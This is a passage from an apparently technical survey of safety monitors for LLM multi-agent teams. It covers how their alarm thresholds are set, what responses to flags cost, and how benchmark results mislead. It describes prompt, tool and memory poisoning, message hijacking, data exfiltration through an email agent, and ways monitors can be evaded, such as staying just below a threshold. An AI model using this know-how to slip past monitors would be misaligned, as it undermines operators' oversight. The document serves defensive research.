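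Miao and colleagues fixed the number of agents to flag because some older detectors can give nearly every agent a high score, so a simple threshold could flag the whole team and stop all communication. Fixing the number makes it fairer to compare how well detectors rank agents, but an operator doesn't know how many attackers there are.

Miao and colleagues therefore also tested BlindGuard with a score threshold of 0.5, using commonsense questions and two kinds of attack in four topologies. In five of the eight combinations, the attack success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points higher than when BlindGuard flagged three agents. In the other three, it was five to six points higher. Every team still contained three attackers, so the test does not show how many agents the threshold would flag in a team with no attackers.

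The threshold of 0.5 also does not fit BlindGuard's published formula, which scores an agent by the negative of its average similarity to the team. With eight agents, at most one can score above 0.5, so Miao and colleagues presumably rescaled the scores first. If they rescaled them so that the highest score in each team was 1, the monitor would flag at least one agent in every clean team.

### A quantile of harmless scores

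A developer with clean runs can set the threshold by choosing what share of them the monitor may flag. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. Its monitor, FGLGuard, lets several organisations train a detector together by exchanging model updates instead of their agents' conversations.

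Sort the M harmless scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position

k = ⌈(1 − ρ) × M⌉ + 1

as the threshold, where ρ is the share to flag and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With the ten harmless scores above and a ρ of 10 per cent, k is 10. The threshold is therefore 0.70, and the monitor flags one harmless run.

A threshold of 0.46 would flag the same harmless run, but it would catch three of the four attacks instead of two. The developer can't see that difference without example attacks, so it makes sense to use the lowest threshold within the budget. FGLGuard's actual search tries every multiple of 0.01 as well as the observed scores, so it would choose 0.46 here.

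With a false-positive budget of 5 per cent, the method needs at least 20 clean runs. With fewer, k is greater than M and the monitor never raises an alarm. A budget of 1 per cent needs at least 100 runs. Yu, Jiang and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the runs used to set the threshold. New traffic may have a different false-positive rate.

### The best recall within a false-positive budget

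If the developer also has labelled attacks, FGLGuard chooses the threshold τ that gives

the highest recall(τ), subject to false-positive rate(τ) ≤ ρ

In the example, a budget of 10 per cent rules out a threshold of 0.40, which flags two harmless runs. A threshold of 0.60 catches three attacks, the most possible within the budget. If two thresholds catch the same number of attacks, FGLGuard uses the one with fewer false alarms. Yu, Jiang and colleagues used a budget of 10 per cent in live tests and 5 per cent on harmless traffic, where there are no attacks to catch and the rule becomes the quantile rule.

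FGLGuard compares this threshold with the highest score among the agent about to act and the agents that write to it. The developer has to calibrate the threshold on this highest score. For example, if an agent and the two that write to it each exceed a threshold in 5 per cent of harmless runs, the highest of the three scores could exceed it in 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³, if the scores are independent).

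A false-alarm budget can also produce a monitor that detects nothing. Yu, Jiang and colleagues tried a detector developed on other kinds of task on AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents that use tools. Its threshold came out at 1.0, and it never raised an alarm. This can happen when more than a tenth of the harmless runs score close to 1, because no lower threshold would then keep false alarms within a 10 per cent budget. An operator who checked only the false-alarm rate would see zero and miss the failure.

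### The median plus a margin

SAIGuard calculates an error for each agent and for the whole team, which measures how badly a model trained on clean runs rebuilds their state after a message. It sets the threshold at

median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the errors from their own median. The setting k controls how wide the margin is, and Shi and colleagues use 3.

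Take five errors from clean runs: 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.15. The median is 0.12. The distances from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.03, and their median is 0.01. The threshold is therefore

0.12 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.01 = 0.164

Medians are useful here because a few bad values barely affect them. If an unnoticed attack had raised the last error from 0.15 to 0.90, the threshold would still be 0.164. The more familiar rule, the mean plus three standard deviations, would give about 1.21, so the monitor would miss even the attack that distorted the threshold.

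The choice of threshold rule made little difference in SAIGuard's own tests. On PoisonRAG, replacing the median rule with one based on a normal distribution lowered precision from 98.4 to 97.4 per cent and recall from 99.0 to 98.4 per cent. Shi and colleagues calibrated on clean runs, so there was probably little contamination for the median rule to resist.

The false-positive rate for a given k depends on how the errors are distributed, whereas a budget sets the rate directly. If errors follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation, and a k of 3 flags about 0.13 per cent of harmless errors. But SAIGuard's errors are squared distances, which cannot be negative and may include a few very large values. If they followed an exponential distribution, the same k would flag 5.9 per cent.

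SAIGuard raises an alarm if the team's error or any agent's error is too high, so each check of an eight-agent team has nine chances of a false alarm. If those chances were independent, the overall false-alarm rate would be 1.2 per cent with normally distributed errors and 42 per cent with exponentially distributed ones. They are not independent, because SAIGuard calculates the team's error from the agents' states, but the developer still needs to measure the combined rate.

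Shi and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same clean runs they used to train the model. A model often rebuilds its training data more accurately than new data, which could make the threshold too low for live use. Shi and colleagues varied k from 1 to 6 and found the most stable results between 2 and 4, with more false alarms below that range and more missed attacks above it.

### When attacks are rare

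This formula shows how far precision falls when attacks are rare:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of agents that are bad. Suppose a monitor with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate checks 100,000 agents.

| Share of agents that are bad | Bad agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Flags that are right |
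|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 8 | 33,750 | 3,125 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Both rows use the same detector and threshold. In the common test, nearly every flag is correct. When one agent in a thousand is bad, however, the operator gets about 55 false flags for each true one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little effort, but not if it cuts an agent off from the team.

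Published tests contain far more attacks than most operators are likely to see. In the three main test sets that Yu, Jiang and colleagues used, between 38 and 53 per cent of the runs were unsafe, which they note is a higher share than in real traffic. In a version with only 5 per cent unsafe runs, spread unevenly between organisations, the detector caught 22 per cent of the unsafe runs with the false-positive rate capped at 10 per cent. In 1,000 such runs, it would correctly flag 11 and falsely flag up to 95.

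If one agent in a thousand is bad, the monitor in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 per cent for half its flags to be right. A developer would need about 3,300 independent checks on clean data without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below that level.

### When the monitor checks every agent in every round

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent per check can affect most tasks. If eight agents each answer in four rounds, the monitor makes 32 checks. On a clean task, it will raise an average of 1.6 false flags (32 × 0.05). If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is

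1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

The checks will probably not be independent, because an honest agent with an unusual style may trigger an alarm in every round. If each agent's result were the same in all four rounds, the chance of any false flag would fall to 34 per cent. The average number of false flags per task would still be 1.6, so fewer tasks would be affected, but each affected task would have more false flags.

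To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of clean tasks, the monitor could use a false-alarm rate of 0.16 per cent per check, assuming the checks are independent. A better method is to record the highest score in each clean task and apply the quantile rule to those scores. This method works even if the checks are dependent, and it needs at least 20 clean tasks for a 5 per cent limit. In its main live set-up, FGLGuard checks only the final answer, which avoids much of the problem of repeated checks.

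### BlindGuard's false alarms on harmless work

A threshold can cause too many false alarms even on ordinary tasks. Yu, Jiang and colleagues calibrated BlindGuard for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but it blocked 12 to 30 per cent of the traffic when they tested it on harmless exam and maths questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the agents' accuracy fell from 45.0 per cent without a monitor to 34.3 per cent with BlindGuard.

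FGLGuard blocked between 0 and 5 per cent of answers on six kinds of harmless task, so it met the same target. Judging from the published percentages, most of the test sets had about 140 questions, so a block rate of 5 per cent is about seven answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 10 per cent. BlindGuard's rates are so far above the target that they are probably not due to chance.

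Yu, Jiang and colleagues say BlindGuard over-blocks because it normalises scores within each graph. A score then shows how an agent compares with its own team, and the same score can mean something different in another team. For example, under BlindGuard's formula, four honest agents that write nearly the same thing, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, each score −0.925. Four honest agents that work on different parts of a job, with a similarity of 0.5, each score −0.625. A threshold of −0.8 would flag nobody in the first team and everybody in the second.

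This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Yu, Jiang and colleagues apply it to detectors with relative scores in general. XG-Guard is one of these, because it normalises its scores over a batch of conversations, but it lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points on the same three question sets. If it blocked right and wrong answers equally often, a 2.1-point loss on MMLU-Pro would mean that it blocked about 5 per cent of answers, as intended. Something else about BlindGuard, or about how its scores changed between the calibration questions and the test questions, probably also contributed.

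### What to record so that the threshold can be corrected

The monitor should record every check, including those that raised no alarm. An operator who stores only the alarms can count the false ones but cannot work out what a lower threshold would have caught.

| What to record | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The raw score and the normalised score | Try a new threshold on past runs |
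| The threshold, and the versions of the detector, embedding model and agents' language model | Find out which change moved the scores |
| The kind of task, team size, topology and round | Calculate false-positive rates for each kind of work, per check and per task |
| What the monitor did | Exclude later scores that its own action affected |
| The later verdict, and who or what gave it | Count right and wrong flags |

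The model versions matter because companies that provide language models over the internet may update them without notice, as Pan and colleagues warn. An update could change how honest agents write and make an old threshold unsuitable.

The source of the labels matters because they can be wrong too. For one of their test sets, Yu, Jiang and colleagues used a specialised model to label runs as safe or unsafe, then had GPT-5 check a sample. For FGLGuard's runs, Cohen's kappa between the two models was only 0.38 to 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be real attacks that the labelling model missed.

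To estimate how many attacks the monitor misses, someone also has to review a random sample of the checks that raised no alarm. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, and a reviewer finds one attack in a sample of 200. The best estimate is 50 missed attacks, but the true number could plausibly be from a few to about 275. Reviewing extra cases just below the threshold would show more precisely what lowering it slightly would catch, but the operator has to keep these cases separate from the random sample when estimating the total.

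Before changing the threshold, the operator can test the new value on stored scores from runs that weren't used to choose it. Recalibrating automatically on recent traffic is riskier, because an attacker who stays just below the threshold could gradually push it up.

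## What to do when an agent or a message is flagged

How low an operator can set the threshold depends partly on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a response prevents harm worth B if the flag is right and costs C if it is wrong. On average, the response is worthwhile when the probability that the flag is right exceeds

C / (B + C)

If B is 30 and C is 10, more than a quarter of the flags need to be right. If C is only 1, about 3 per cent is enough. So a monitor could use a low threshold for a mild response and a higher one for a drastic response. The probability in this formula is the precision. The operator has to measure it, because a flag with a raw score of 0.9 is not necessarily 90 per cent likely to be right.

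### What each response costs

| Response | Cost if the flag is wrong | Problem that remains if the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the agent's outgoing links | The team loses that agent's contributions | The agent can still use its tools, and agents it has infected keep the false claim |
| Isolate the agent | The team loses its contributions, and the agent loses the information it needs for its own work | Infected agents keep the false claim |
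| Restore the agent | The agent loses useful memories added since the clean copy and repeats some work | Emails already sent and data already leaked |
| Block one message | The recipient misses the message | The sender can write another |
| Regenerate one message | One extra model call and a short delay | A compromised sender can write the same thing again |
| Rewire the team | Messages take longer routes, or whole groups lose contact | Agents that the attack has already reached |
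| Call a person | The reviewer's time, and a delay if the action has to wait | Any harm done before the person decides |

Most of the graph detectors described so far cut links. An agent that G-Safeguard cuts off still receives messages, and it keeps its tools and its vote on the final answer unless the developer removes those separately. Wang and colleagues mention two milder options: filtering the flagged agent's messages or alerting the user.

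The defence in *From Spark to Fire* sits between the agents, splits each outgoing message into separate claims, and delivers only the claims that pass its checks. If something needs correcting, it sends feedback to the sender. It treats every new claim as untrusted until the defence's record of earlier claims or an outside verification tool confirms it. A wrong flag blocks one claim instead of a whole message, but a true new claim may have to wait for confirmation.

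### Cutting links in a star of eight agents

In a star network of eight agents, the outer agents (leaves) can reach one another only through the hub. Before any cut, information can travel between all 56 ordered pairs of agents.

| Action | Links left, of 14 | Pairs that can still communicate, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one leaf's outgoing link | 13 | 49 |
| Isolate one leaf | 12 | 42 |
| Cut the hub's outgoing links | 7 | 7 |
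| Isolate the hub | 0 | 0 |

Cutting a leaf's outgoing link removes one contributor, and the other seven agents carry on as before. Cutting the hub's outgoing links stops all coordination, because the leaves receive messages only from the hub. The hub can still read the leaves' seven answers, and a debating team could at least vote on them. A team with a central orchestrator, such as Magentic-One, would stop working because no agent would receive a new assignment.

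False alarms add up over repeated checks, so it would make sense to use a higher threshold for the hub than for a leaf, or to check the hub's messages one at a time.

*MESA* (2026) ranks the links in a team by their importance for security, and some of its measures also indicate how much cutting a link would disrupt the team. One is edge betweenness, the share of shortest routes that use a link. In the star of eight, each link is on 7 of the 56 shortest routes, compared with only one in a complete graph. Another measure identifies links that have no alternative route, which includes every link in a star. *MESA* treats high values as signs that an attacker could do more damage through a link, so cutting the links that most need protection would also cause the most disruption.

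The hub may also be the agent most likely to need attention. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the centre of a star network had the highest risk of a cascading failure because it was exposed to every disturbance, though the agents studied were not language models.

Experiments have not yet shown how much damage results from wrongly flagging a hub. Shi and colleagues argue that isolating a suspect agent does more damage when the agent is central, but in their tests G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard averaged 76 to 81 per cent task accuracy in stars and 77 to 80 per cent in chains. Those averages cover flags on both hubs and leaves, whether the flags were correct or wrong.

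Cutting links also leaves the agents' original errors in place. In Wang and colleagues' tests on commonsense questions in star graphs, guarded teams finished with an attack success rate between 29 and 34 per cent, within five points of where each had started. Unguarded teams finished between 41 and 74 per cent.

### Rewiring the team

A monitor can also change the connections around a suspect agent. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to track the team's interactions over time and calculate two measures of risk. Node risk entropy measures the risk of each agent, and edge attack conductivity measures the risk of each link, presumably by how easily an attack could travel along it. TopoSHIELD then cuts high-risk links and isolates compromised communities (groups of closely connected agents).

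The name "node risk entropy" could mislead an operator, because entropy normally measures uncertainty. An agent with an attack probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, while one with a probability of 0.99 has only 0.08 bits. If TopoSHIELD uses the term this way, the highest values would belong to agents with attack probabilities near 0.5, not to the most obvious attackers.

Isolating a community can contain an attack by removing fewer links than cutting off its agents one at a time, but it can also isolate honest agents. For example, suppose a team of eight is divided into two groups of four. Every agent exchanges messages with the others in its group, and one two-way connection joins the groups, which makes 26 one-way links in all. If an attack has spread through one group, cutting the two links between the groups contains it, while cutting the outgoing links of all four suspects would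 remove 13. But if only one of the four is compromised, isolating the group leaves three honest agents shut in with the attacker, and the other group loses four contributors instead of one.

Huang and colleagues report that TopoSHIELD reduced toxicity by 58 per cent with GPT-4o while keeping the success rate above 90 per cent, and that it outperformed existing defences. The toxicity reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall from 0.50 to 0.21 or from 0.05 to 0.02. Similarly, a success rate of 90 per cent would be a small drop if the team achieved 92 per cent without the defence, but a larger one if it achieved 99 per cent.

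Both of these interventions remove links, but in a star, an operator might also want to add some. If a ring of two-way links joins the seven leaves before the monitor cuts the hub's outgoing links, 49 of the 56 pairs can still communicate, the same number as after losing one leaf. Any leaf is then at most three steps from any other. The new links would have to be on the list of permitted routes, and they would let a compromised leaf reach others without going through the hub.

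### Restoring agents and replaying their work

INFA-Guard, described earlier, replaces attackers and rewrites infected agents' replies. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to find where the harmful content entered, repair that point and rerun everything that depended on it.

PropGuard's graph has one node for each agent in each round. A small graph neural network scores each node's risk based on the agent's reply. A trained language-model agent called the inspector starts at the highest-scoring nodes and moves to neighbouring ones, reading the messages, memories and tool results there, until it has a connected set of suspicious steps. PropGuard then judges whether each step is harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.

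A harmful step counts as a source if no other harmful step leads into it. Suppose an attacker has poisoned agent 3's memory in the four-agent team, and agent 4 has copied the false claim. Agent 3's step is the source, because agent 1's message to it was sound. PropGuard cleans the memory, then reruns the later steps of agents 3 and 4. Agents 1 and 2 keep their work, because nothing they read came from agent 3.

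The table shows ASR in per cent for teams arranged in a chain.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (commonsense) | 52.0 | 26.7 | 29.7 | 16.0 |
| Prompt (MMLU) | 40.7 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 12.3 |
| Prompt (maths) | 24.7 | 23.0 | 24.3 | 8.0 |
| Tool | 44.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Memory | 29.3 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 6.7 |

Yan and colleagues found that PropGuard, their own method, had the lowest attack success rate in every row of their results table. This did not always mean that it defended more tasks. On commonsense questions, PropGuard and G-Safeguard both defended 75 per cent of tasks, even though PropGuard left fewer agents with bad answers. In tree graphs, PropGuard defended 83 per cent of tasks on the same questions, compared with 73 per cent for G-Safeguard.

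The inspector also needs to be trained on labelled data from simulated attacks, where the experimenters know every step the harmful content reached. If PropGuard picks the wrong source, it wastes model calls repeating sound work, and the real source can contaminate the new run.

Replaying a step is safe when it produces an answer in a debate, but not for every action. If agent 4 has already sent an email or paid an invoice, replaying the step could repeat the email or payment. The developer has to mark such actions so that the replay uses their stored results or asks for approval.

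### When the alarm comes too late

A monitor that reads agents' outputs cannot act until there is an output to read, and by then a tool call may already have leaked data. In the email assistant described earlier, an attack on the user's calendar might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What a monitor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider's email reaches the Responder | Block the email |
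| 2 | The Responder proposes a reply with the user's schedule in it | Refuse the reply or ask for a new one |
| 3 | The email tool sends the reply | Nothing that recovers the schedule |
| 4 | The round ends and the monitor scores the Responder's output | Flag the Responder |
| 5 | The next round begins without the Responder's outgoing links | Protect the other agents |

G-Safeguard acts at steps 4 and 5. It may identify the Responder correctly and protect every other agent, but the outsider already has the schedule.

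False claims can also reach many agents before the first check. In Wang and colleagues' formal description, each agent runs after the agents it reads and uses their replies from the same round. In a one-way chain of eight agents, a false claim could therefore pass from the first to the last in one round, before G-Safeguard has scored any of them.

FGLGuard, the monitor that Yu, Jiang and colleagues developed, acts at step 2, where it allows one rewrite before it refuses. SAIGuard can act at step 1, but an earlier check has less evidence to use. At step 1, the monitor can examine a suspicious email, but the Responder might have ignored that email anyway. By step 2, the Responder has proposed a reply, and the monitor can check whether it contains the schedule.

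### How SAIGuard tests a message before delivery

SAIGuard, from June 2026, estimates what a message would do to the team before any agent reads it. It keeps a simulated copy of the team's state, in which a list of numbers represents each agent's role, memory, tools and earlier exchanges. When a message arrives, SAIGuard goes through these steps:

1. It turns the message into numbers and attaches them to the recipient in the copy. Every other agent gets zeros in the same place.
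2. A graph neural network spreads the numbers along the links. Each layer stands for roughly one round of communication.
3. SAIGuard combines the agents' new numbers into a single list for the whole team.
4. It calculates the rebuilding errors described earlier, for each agent and for the team, and intervenes before delivery if any error exceeds its threshold.

In the four-agent team, agent 1 writes to agents 2 and 3, and both write to agent 4. A message with the number 0.8 arrives for agent 1. In this example, each layer averages an agent's own number with those of the agents that write to it.

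| Agent | On arrival | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The message has affected all four agents. If it had entered at agent 4, which writes to nobody, the other three would have stayed at 0 and agent 4 would have ended at 0.09. The size of a message's effect on the simulated team can therefore depend on where it enters.

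The simulation does not run the agents' language models, so it takes little compute but cannot predict, for example, whether agent 2 would reject the message as nonsense. Shi and colleagues used two layers, so in a one-way chain of eight agents, a message to agent 1 affects the simulated states of agents 2 and 3 but not those of agents 4 to 8.

SAIGuard handles a flagged message according to where it came from. It blocks a harmful message from outside the team. If an attacker has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again, so the sender keeps its place in the team. Wrongly flagging an internal message therefore adds one model call. Wrongly flagging an outside message could do more harm, for example if the user never receives a genuine email.

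### The pilot behind the design

Shi and colleagues based the design on a pilot with six agents. They ran the same task with and without a tool attack on one agent, and measured how far the attacked state differed from the normal one:

deviation = size of (attacked state − normal state) / size of normal state × 100%

No agent deviated by more than 3.00 per cent, but the state of the whole team deviated by 51.78 per cent. The researchers conclude that an attack can look minor at every agent and still have a large effect on the system, so a monitor needs to check both the individual agents and the system as a whole.

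This could be a real effect of communication or a result of the arithmetic. Suppose two agents' normal states are 100 and −90, which total 10. If an attack changes them to 103 and −87.3, each has deviated by 3 per cent, but the total is now 15.7, a deviation of 57 per cent. If the normal states had been 100 and 90, deviations of 3 per cent would have moved the total by at most 3 per cent. The total can show a large deviation because the agents' numbers nearly cancel out. Measuring the deviation between two clean runs of the same task would help to separate this arithmetic effect from the effect of the attack.

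SAIGuard may also fail to act on the kind of attack the pilot describes. Shi and colleagues give a version that checks several messages at once. If the team's error is too high, this version stops only the messages for which an agent's error is also too high. As written, an attack that made only the team's error too high would set off the alarm, but SAIGuard would still deliver every message.

The simulation modestly improved detection. In the PoisonRAG test, removing the simulation lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 98.7 to 96.0 per cent. Removing the team-level part of the training loss lowered the score to 97.8 per cent.

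### SAIGuard compared with guards that cut links

Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with six other defences on four kinds of attack, using teams of eight agents and three attacks at a time. In one kind, communication hijacking, the attacker alters messages in transit. The table shows results for SAIGuard and the three defences built for agent teams, as percentages averaged over chain, tree, star and random graphs.

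| Defence | Accuracy, average | ASR, average | ASR, prompt | ASR, tool | ASR, memory | ASR, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.78 | 34.62 | 19.26 | 54.06 | 51.16 | 13.99 |
| G-Safeguard | 79.52 | 17.36 | 9.38 | 18.09 | 39.65 | 2.32 |
| BlindGuard | 76.07 | 20.29 | 12.50 | 28.10 | 39.77 | 0.78 |
| XG-Guard | 80.13 | 16.51 | 9.06 | 17.51 | 38.99 | 0.46 |
| SAIGuard | 89.83 | 5.37 | 8.49 | 9.62 | 3.36 | 0.00 |

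SAIGuard has the best average on both measures. However, Shi and colleagues developed SAIGuard and ran the comparison themselves, and about 80 per cent of its lead over XG-Guard in average ASR comes from the memory attacks.

The memory-attack results probably reflect how successful attacks were counted. Most of the attack success rates are multiples of 1/320, which fits eight agents each answering 40 questions. If the count includes all eight agents, the three attackers alone can produce a rate of 37.5 per cent, however well a guard protects the other five. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard all scored just above that, between 39 and 40 per cent.

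If we assume that the attackers always gave the wrong answer, we can estimate the ASR among the five honest agents. Without a defence, it is 22 per cent, close to the 23 per cent that Miao and colleagues measured on the same kind of attack. With XG-Guard, it is 2.4 per cent, slightly below SAIGuard's 3.4. Using this estimate would lower XG-Guard's average over the four attacks from 16.5 per cent to 7.4, only two points above SAIGuard's.

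In these tests, SAIGuard replaced the harmful prompts it detected with harmless ones, so the three attackers became ordinary agents again. This is an advantage over cutting them off, but it comes from restoring agents, not from simulating messages. It also requires a harmless replacement. An operator can restore an approved system prompt, but has no harmless version of a stranger's malicious email to substitute.

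The way accuracy is measured also favours restoration. Shi and colleagues generally count a team as right if at least half of its eight agents are right. If three attackers are always wrong, at least four of the five honest agents must be right. If each honest agent is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the team succeeds 74 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent when all eight agents are honest. A team that cuts an agent's links should therefore also exclude its vote. On memory attacks, accuracy was 78 per cent with XG-Guard and 94 per cent with SAIGuard.

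The results on tool attacks better support checking messages early. The attack success rate (ASR) for these attacks is meant to cover only agents that were not attackers. SAIGuard lowered it to 9.6 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for XG-Guard. Task accuracy was 88 per cent with SAIGuard and 68 per cent with XG-Guard. On prompt injection and hijacking, SAIGuard led the best other guard by less than one percentage point in both ASR and accuracy, which is too small to mean much with so few questions.

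Every team in the comparison was under attack, so the accuracy figures do not measure how much any of these guards would impair ordinary work. SAIGuard also reads only text, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may miss instructions hidden in images, audio or video.

### When to call a person

A person can often settle a case that a detector cannot, for instance by asking the user whether a payment was intended. But a team of agents that has to wait for a person is no longer fully automatic. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a drawback, along with extra computing and lost usefulness. Automatic checks have drawbacks too, since 33 of the 41 defences in that survey need additional computing, and 18 of those rely heavily on another language model.

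The reviewer's time can easily become the main limit. In the earlier example with one bad agent in a thousand, the monitor raised 5,085 flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 424 hours. If the monitor triggered regeneration of the message in most cases and sent only 2 per cent of the flags to a person, the review would take about eight and a half hours.

Human review matters most when acting on a false flag and ignoring a correct one would both do serious harm, as with a flag on the hub or on an agent about to send money. The software should hold the action until the person answers, since a review after the payment, like a monitor that reads outputs, comes too late to prevent the harm. The operator must also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. Holding a payment overnight may do little harm, but holding a hub's messages that long stops the whole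 team.

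## Testing a monitor outside the setting it was built in

Operators rely on detection rates that researchers measured in other settings when they set a threshold or decide when to call a person. Most of those researchers used nearly the same test bed, and a detector that does well on it can fail on other tasks.

### The shared test bed

In the usual test, about eight agents answer a multiple-choice or maths question over three rounds, and an attacker controls three of the agents. Miao et al., Pan et al. and Shi et al. all use this set-up or a close variant, with the agents connected in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. Many of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Shi et al. used newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, and made their comparison fairer by giving every defence the same team, roles and links, but the task was still answering questions.

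The test bed has advantages. Experimenters know which agents they compromised, so the labels are certain, and a program can grade most of the answers. But all eight agents do the same job, so honest messages resemble one another, as BlindGuard and XG-Guard require. Every team also contains attackers, so the tests cannot measure false alarms on teams without attackers or show whether a monitor would notice a team that goes wrong without being attacked.

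The teams also stay the same throughout. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, points out that real teams may add agents, change routes and pass on permissions as they work. A claim that a monitor can handle three attackers in a team of eight means little if a compromised agent can start copies of itself, since five copies would give the attacker 8 of 13 agents.

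Yang and colleagues also ask whether an attack depends on the team. Repeating the attack with the links between agents removed is one way to test this. If it succeeds just as often, the weakness lies in the individual agents, and a graph monitor is the wrong way to fix it. The Llama agents described earlier, which were vulnerable to tool attacks on their own, are an example.

### What FGLGuard learns from

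Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested monitors well beyond this test bed. They ran G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard on the same data as their own monitor, FGLGuard, which was described earlier and sets its threshold from a false-alarm budget.

| Test set | Runs | What goes wrong | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 | Agents with tools act unsafely, for example by leaking private data | A specialised language model |
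| R-Judge | 568 | Agents act unsafely in recorded interactions | People |
| AgentDojo | 239 | Agents follow instructions hidden in the data they read | A program that checks whether the attack reached its goal |
| Commonsense and PoisonRAG | Not stated | Planted attackers mislead the team | The experimenters |

For Agent-SafetyBench, teams of four GPT-5-nano agents worked on each task for up to four rounds. Their connections formed a random graph with a density of 0.2, or about 2.4 of the 12 possible directed links. Yu, Jiang and colleagues turned the R-Judge and AgentDojo records into chains, so the results on those two datasets probably depend more on the text than on who wrote to whom.

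The labelling model judges each Agent-SafetyBench run as a whole, so all four agents in an unsafe run get the label "unsafe", including any that did nothing wrong. Labelling only the agent that gave the final answer barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.705 instead of 0.708. Yu, Jiang and colleagues also use that agent's score as the score for the whole run. On this data, FGLGuard therefore learns to recognise unsafe runs, but not to identify the agent responsible.

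The scoring network closely follows G-Safeguard's, but each agent starts with the average embedding of its messages from the last three rounds. The links are also meant to carry information, but as Yu, Jiang and colleagues describe them, every link into an agent carries the receiving agent's own messages. An agent's incoming links therefore all have the same numbers, which can do little to distinguish one sender from another.

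### Training without pooling the logs

Companies may be unable to share logs that contain customers' prompts and internal documents. Sharing embeddings would not solve this, because earlier research recovered nearly the exact text from sentence embeddings. FGLGuard instead uses federated learning, in which the model travels and the logs stay where they are:

1. A server sends the current model to every operator.
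2. Each operator trains it on its own logs for two passes.
3. The operators send back their versions of the model.
4. The server averages them into a new shared model and starts again, 40 times in all.

An operator with unusual data could pull its version far from the others. Each operator therefore minimises

loss = prediction loss + (μ / 2) × (distance from the shared model)²

with μ set at 0.01. The second term makes large departures from the shared model costly.

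The averaging also has to prevent the largest operator from dominating. The server gives each operator the weight

weight = (1 / number of domains) × (operator's nodes / all nodes in its domain)

where a domain is a kind of work and each node is one agent in one run. Suppose two operators handle email, with 900 and 300 nodes, and a third handles banking, with 300. Weighting by size alone would give them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The formula gives them 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so banking counts as much as email. In a test with four domains, size weighting lowered AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.589 to 0.519 and on R-Judge from 0.797 to 0.713, while Agent-SafetyBench, the largest domain, gained three points.

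Training a shared model helped when the operators had similar data. With four operators holding 400 Agent-SafetyBench runs each, separately trained detectors averaged 0.666 and the shared model reached 0.726. The shared model scored only 0.578 in the test where their data differed most, in which two of the four had no unsafe runs. Separate training scored 0.509 in that test, and a detector trained on pooled logs scored about 0.70. This is a serious limit because operators who see different attacks have the most to gain from sharing.

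One shared model also scored within 0.03 AUROC of a model trained on the pooled data in each of the four domains. Detectors trained on other domains averaged only 0.537 to 0.573. An operator therefore has to contribute its own runs and cannot simply borrow a detector from a company that does different work.

The logs stay local, but each operator sends out model updates, along with a score and a label for every run used to set the threshold. Yu, Jiang and colleagues simulated the operators on one computer, so their study does not establish how much an outsider could learn from that traffic.

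### One chance to rewrite

FGLGuard scores the answering agent and the agents that write to it. If the highest score reaches the threshold, FGLGuard prompts the answering agent to rewrite its answer once, removing anything unsafe while still completing the legitimate parts of the request. It then scores the new version in the same way and sends the user either that version or a refusal.

Only 6 of 74 rewrites passed the second check. The rule makes passing difficult because the agent's starting numbers are averages over its last three rounds, and a rewrite changes only one of those rounds. A rewrite also does nothing about a suspicious sender. If the threshold is 0.5 and an agent that writes to the answering agent scores 0.7, the highest score will normally stay at 0.7 even if the new answer is harmless.

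When FGLGuard allowed a rewrite, teams completed 77.2 per cent of the tasks they could do safely, compared with 72.5 per cent when it refused immediately. Six released answers could account for the whole gain only if at most 127 of the 400 test tasks could be done safely. If there were more, part of the gain came from something else, such as chance differences between runs.

FGLGuard stopped far fewer unsafe runs than one might expect from its AUROC. With the rewrite, 35 per cent of all runs were unsafe and were not blocked. If 46 per cent of runs were unsafe to begin with, as in the stored test data, FGLGuard blocked fewer than a quarter of the unsafe runs.

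### What happened to the older detectors on new data

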